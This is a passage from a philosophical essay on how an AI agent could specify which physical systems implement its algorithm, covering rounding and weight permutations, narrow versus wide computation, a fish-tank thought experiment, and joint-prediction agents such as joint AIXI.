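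The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights, which are numbers adjusted in training, and adds up the results, layer by layer. The same code can forecast rain with one set of weights and play chess with another, so the code alone is too coarse a specification of an agent's algorithm.

The exact list of weights is too fine a description of the algorithm. If we swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, the list changes but the network computes the same function, apart from rounding. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10^157 possible orders. If each unit has its own equation, all these versions would count as one algorithm under Moschovakis's relation, because the order of the equations doesn't matter.

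Rounding can affect what a network does. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 1 and −1,000. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,001, rounds that to 1,000, and ends with a total of 0. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, the total is 1. A network that opens a valve whenever the total exceeds 0.5 will keep the valve closed in the first case and open it in the second.

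Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last digits of a sum. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the processor is handling at once. Storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory introduces further errors. Most of these errors leave a language model's next word unchanged, but they can change it when two words have nearly equal scores. That word becomes part of the model's next input, so the rest of the text may differ too.

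If the agent's specification includes every rounding step, the same network run on two different chips may count as two algorithms. If it requires exact arithmetic with real numbers, no digital computer runs it. The specification could allow small errors, as approximate causal abstraction does, but a small error in the total can produce the opposite action.

Random choices raise a different problem. Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 70% and "green" 30%, and the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. One program answers "red" when the number is below 0.7, and another answers "red" when it is above 0.3. Both have the right probabilities, but they give different answers for 60% of the possible numbers. Both programs fit a specification that includes only the probabilities. But if the random number counts as an input, they are different algorithms, and the agent has to look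 for random numbers among its percepts.

The surrounding software matters as well. A language model's network only calculates probabilities for the next word. Another program chooses the word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It may also insert instructions, store notes or search the web. If the agent is the network alone, its earlier words are among its inputs, and one server may be running it on a thousand conversations at once. If the agent is a single conversation together with this software, its run can move to another server between words. Deleting the stored notes would not change the network's algorithm, but it might remove the memories of an agent that includes the software.

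### Does the agent's own source code settle the level?

Kosoy's agent knows its own source code, but this may not give it a specification that needs no observer, because the text of a program doesn't always determine what the program computes. Blass and colleagues note that C sometimes lets the compiler decide which part of an expression to evaluate first. Suppose a program subtracts one input from another with the expression "read() − read()". If the inputs are 5 and then 3, the result is 2 with one compiler and −2 with another. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether such a choice affects the result.

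The text also contains details that usually make no difference, such as variable names. Even these can matter, since a name millions of characters long would crash some compilers.

Blass and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by describing a program as a set of possible states, a set of starting states and a rule for the next state. They apply this to two programs that use the answers to 63 yes-or-no questions to choose a result. One looks up six answers, and each answer determines which question comes next. The other looks up all 63 and finds the result in an enormous table. If each program finishes in one step, the two have the same description when the state records only the result, but not when it also records which answers the program looked up. Blass and colleagues don't think either way of defining the state is always right, and the state should include the lookups if they matter to whoever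 is describing the program.

An agent could follow this advice by including everything that its percepts, memories and decisions depend on, and nothing else. The specification would then include a stored forecast, but not the value of M or the processor's voltages. If the agent can read a clock and notice that its hardware is slow, the clock readings are inputs, so the specification needn't mention the hardware. A specification at this level excludes fewer true copies than one in machine code, and admits fewer lookup tables than one at the function level. But the level now depends on the agent's purposes as well as its source code.

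The agent must also decide which parts of itself are program and which are memory. Suppose a network keeps adjusting its weights while it acts. If the weights are part of the algorithm, each adjustment makes the agent a different algorithm, and its earlier memories belong to a previous one. If the algorithm consists of the learning rule and the starting weights, the later weights are memories, and the agent remains the same algorithm while it learns. A copy made from today's weights would then start in the middle of a run. Under Kosoy and Appel's requirement of an unbroken chain of memories, the copy's history would count as real only if the earlier steps had also run somewhere in the same world.

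## Must the computation be connected to the agent's sensors and actuators?

An agent that has written down its algorithm still has to decide whether a machine needs working cameras and motors to count as running it. Implementation is narrow if it depends only on what is inside the system, and wide if it also depends on the system's connections to its surroundings. Suppose someone removes the computer from a robot and leaves it running on a bench. On a narrow view, the computer still runs the same algorithm because nothing inside it has changed, but on a wide view it may not, because it is no longer connected to the robot's cameras and motors.

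### A mind without working senses

Chalmers's conditions for implementation don't depend on the system's environment, so they can apply even to a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Chalmers gave two accounts of this case. The first places the inputs at the optic nerve or the visual cortex and moves the outputs inward too, so a nerve signal that would normally move a hand could count as an output. The second uses a combinatorial-state automaton with no inputs.

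These accounts have different consequences for an agent in the same condition. If stimulation of the visual cortex is an input, the agent can distinguish a world where its cortex is silent from one where a surgeon stimulates it with an electrode. If the agent specifies itself as a CSA without inputs, it has no percepts to compare with any world. The electrode would only disrupt the automaton, whose rules don't cover outside stimulation.

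*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) gives a different argument for the narrow view. One part of the visual system computes depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. In a world where light travelled along bent paths, this part would still produce the same numbers from the same images, but the numbers would no longer give the depth of anything. Egan concludes that it computes the same mathematical function in every environment, although computing that function enables the organism to see only in some of them.

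An agent can likewise use a narrow test to check whether its algorithm is running, and use the world hypothesis, which includes a law for light, to check whether its percepts are a good guide to its surroundings.

### Computations that extend beyond the body

Wilson argues in *Wide Computationalism* (1994) that a computation can extend beyond the person who carries it out. Most people multiply 37 by 24 on paper, writing down 148 (37 × 4) and 740 (37 × 20) and adding them to get 888. The paper stores the intermediate results, so Wilson counts the person and the paper together as the system that multiplies.

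Wilson finds the same pattern in research on animals. Ants and bees track their position relative to the nest by combining their speed with their heading relative to the sun. In Wilson's view, this computation starts in the environment and ends in the insect. In another example, Edward Hutchins studied how a ship's crew works out the ship's position, and he treats the whole navigation team as one computing system (Kersten 2016, *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism*).

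Egan argued that two people who are identical molecule for molecule must run the same computations. Wilson replies that this follows only if the computing system is the person. Gabriel Segal accepted that systems wider than the person are possible but denied that a person and an environment ever form an integrated system. Wilson thinks the best version of this objection is that we don't need a wider system, because we can always treat the image on the retina, or the map in the insect's brain, as the start of a narrower computation. He answers that insects sometimes update their maps from their surroundings, and that a wide account explains the updates and the map together.

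This reply is about which account explains more, but an agent with a complete world hypothesis doesn't have to choose between explanations. It can test the insect alone and then the insect with its surroundings. Chalmers's condition for CSAs allows this because it requires separate regions, which need not be inside one body. A person with a sheet of paper can therefore implement a multiplication algorithm narrowly if we count the paper as part of the system.

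Kersten objects that Wilson's account of implementation is too liberal because it would count the weather and breathing as computations. He adds that the account doesn't allow for computations that go wrong. But both objections apply equally to accounts that match causes to computational steps inside a single body, so they don't favour the narrow view.

### AND at an airport, OR on an aircraft carrier

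*The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (Harbecke and Shagrir, 2019) defends a stronger kind of wideness, in which the surroundings help determine what a system computes even though they aren't part of the system. In the paper's main example, a marshaller directs aircraft with his arms. He raises one arm if he hears a beep in one ear, both arms if he hears beeps in both, and neither if he hears nothing.

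At an ordinary airport, pilots move forward only when both of the marshaller's arms are up, so Harbecke and Shagrir say that he computes AND. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots lift off again if at least one arm is up, so there they say he computes OR. The beeps and the arm movements are the same in both places. Gualtiero Piccinini had suggested that the sense organs and muscles are enough to tell us what a nervous system computes, but in this example they don't settle whether the marshaller computes AND or OR.

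Harbecke and Shagrir don't think the details of the connection matter. If colleagues whispered "beep" to the marshaller and he pressed buttons to raise a robot's arms, he would plausibly perform the same computation. They also hold that an eye finds the edges of a butterfly's wings whether it looks at the butterfly or at a camera's picture of it on a tablet.

In *Computational Externalism*, Richmond uses colour vision to argue that the brain's environment helps determine which parts of its causal structure count as computational.

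This wide view doesn't have to reintroduce an outside observer, because the pilots are part of the world hypothesis. But the surroundings may not determine a single computation. Suppose a photographer at the airport takes a picture whenever the marshaller raises at least one arm. The marshaller then computes AND for the pilots and OR for the photographer, and we need a reason to prefer the pilots. The view also has the odd consequence that an agent whose algorithm is AND would stop running when it moved from the airport to the carrier, although it would respond to every beep exactly as before.

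### Four systems with the same program

Suppose an agent's program, G, looks after a fish tank. Once a minute, it receives a reading of "warm" or "cold", stores it, and then sends a command to turn the heater on or off. Four identical computers run G:

- **The robot** has a camera pointed at the tank's temperature display and a motorised arm that turns the heater's knob.
- **The replay** receives a recording of the readings from another robot's tank the day before. Its commands go nowhere.
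- **The simulation** is connected to a program that imitates a tank and a heater.
- **The disconnected robot** has its own tank and a working camera, but someone has unplugged its arm.

All four have received "warm, warm, cold". G turns the heater on only after a cold reading, so until now the unplugged arm has made no difference. The next reading depends on the command as follows:

| System | Next reading if G sends "on" | Next reading if G sends "off" |
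|---|---|---|
| Robot | Warm | Cold |
| Replay | Warm | Warm |
| Simulation | Warm | Cold |
| Disconnected robot | Cold | Cold |

On the narrow view, all four computers run G. The replay resembles Bishop's robot with the frozen camera image, because G would still respond correctly if someone changed the recording.

If we require real sensors and working motors, only the robot counts. If we follow Wilson and treat the computer and the tank as one system, with a rule for how the heater affects the temperature, both the robot and the simulation seem to count. A formal description doesn't specify what a tank is made of, so simulated water can follow the same rule as real water. The replay and the disconnected robot don't count, because their readings don't depend on their commands.

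Harbecke and Shagrir don't discuss cases like these, but their account of the butterfly suggests that the replay's readings could still be about a real tank, even though they arrive a day late. It is less clear what the replay or the disconnected robot computes on their view, because nothing in the surroundings responds to its commands.

The narrow view is better for predicting percepts. Each of these computers contains the agent's memories, so the agent could be any of them. If it gives them equal weight, it should expect "warm" with probability 3/4 after sending "on" and 1/4 after sending "off". An agent that considered only the computers with working motors would be certain of "warm" after "on". It would have ruled out an unplugged arm in advance, so it could never learn from a cold reading that its arm was unplugged.

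To choose an action, the agent has to know what its commands affect. If it cares only about real fish, it can ignore the replay and the disconnected robot when it compares "on" with "off", since neither command changes anything for the fish in those cases. The simulation has no motor, but its commands could matter more than a connected robot's if engineers are using it to decide whether to install G in a hundred real tanks. The agent can work this out by tracing the effects of each command through the world hypothesis, so the test for implementation doesn't need to require motors.

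However, the narrow view also includes systems whose percepts are unrelated to their surroundings. If G's readings came from coin flips, it would receive "warm, warm, cold" one time in eight, and its next reading would also be random. In a world with a million such computers and one robot, an agent that gave equal weight to every computer with its memories would be almost certain that its readings were unrelated to its surroundings. A wide view would exclude these computers, but under the narrow view the agent has to decide how much weight to give them.

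### Where does the input begin?

Even a narrow test needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings. A reading reaches the robot's program in stages. The display emits light, the light reaches the lens, the camera sends a signal, and a memory register stores the result. We could call any of these stages the input, and each choice gives a different bridge hypothesis.

The choice makes no difference while everything works, but it does when something goes wrong:

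| World | Display | Light at the lens | Camera signal | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Warm | Warm | Warm | Warm |
| A photo of another display covers the lens | Cold | Warm | Warm | Warm |
| The camera is faulty | Cold | Cold | Warm | Warm |
| The memory is faulty | Cold | Cold | Cold | Warm |

Suppose the agent remembers "warm" and wants to know which of these four worlds it might be in. If the input is the display, only the first world fits, so the agent becomes certain that its camera works and that nobody has covered the lens. If the input is the light, the first two worlds fit, and if the input is the camera signal, the first three fit. The agent can consider all four only if it treats the register as the input.

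This favours a boundary close to the program but doesn't determine exactly where it lies. Kosoy and Appel's agent takes its inputs to be whatever its source code receives, so the boundary depends on which software belongs to the agent. If the agent includes the software that reads the display, its input is an image from the camera. If it doesn't, its input is just the word "warm". The image might show a fingerprint on the lens or the edge of the photo, so an agent that receives it has more evidence about which world it is in.

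A person has no source code that specifies where the computation's inputs are. Chalmers suggests they might be at the optic nerve or the visual cortex. If an injury changed the signals between the two, the person's inputs would depend on which location we chose.

Outputs raise the same difficulty. The robot's output could be the command in its memory, the current in its motor or the position of the knob. Unplugging the arm affects the current and the knob's position but not the command. If we define the output as the knob's position, the disconnected robot gives the wrong output, so it doesn't run G.

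### Predicting actions and percepts together

An agent could avoid these choices by not trying to locate itself in a physical world. It would treat its actions and percepts as one sequence, a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂ and so on, and try to predict how the sequence continues. The standard AIXI agent, by contrast, predicts only the percepts and treats its actions as choices made from outside the world.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict the actions too. If h is the history so far, the agent predicts the percept e that would follow an action a by

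P(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ(h, a) · νᵢ(e | h, a)

Here νᵢ is one hypothesis about the whole sequence, and wᵢ(h, a) is its weight after the agent updates on both the history h and the new action a. The agent therefore treats an action as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first gives the agent a 90% chance of sending "on" and predicts a warm reading next. The second gives a 10% chance of "on" and predicts a cold reading. If the agent considers sending "on", the first hypothesis's weight rises to 0.9, so the agent expects a warm reading with probability 0.9. An agent that treated its action as coming from outside would keep the weights equal and expect a warm reading with probability 0.5.

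Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it as a percept. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the actual percepts falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. For standard AIXI, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

An adversary picks the actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose them, so the result is less damaging than it may sound. A small change to the agent's beliefs also helps. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some hypotheses allow the sequence to stop. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, as long as the sequence never ends. Whether this extends to environments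 with randomness is an open problem.

Part of the difficulty is that joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe, so it has no accurate hypothesis about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same devices. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each covering both the agent's behaviour and its environment. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet this condition, though these are still idealisations with unlimited computing power.

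These agents can also cooperate in ways the standard theory doesn't predict. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each would do better by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that its twin will cooperate too. It doesn't need to find its twin's program in a physical world or decide what would make that program the same as its own.

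But an agent can't use joint prediction to find out what produces its percepts. The simulation and the robot with the fish tank give the same readings after every command, so no sequence of actions and percepts could distinguish them. This matters to an agent that wants to keep real fish alive, but not to AIXI, because AIXI's percepts include the rewards it tries to maximise.

Joint prediction also doesn't explain how to use a hypothesis that consists of a physical law and an initial state. To get a sequence from such a hypothesis, a program has to specify which physical events are the agent's actions and which are its percepts, so it still has to choose the boundary. If the world contains both the robot and the replay, it contains two series of readings, and the program also needs a rule for choosing between them.
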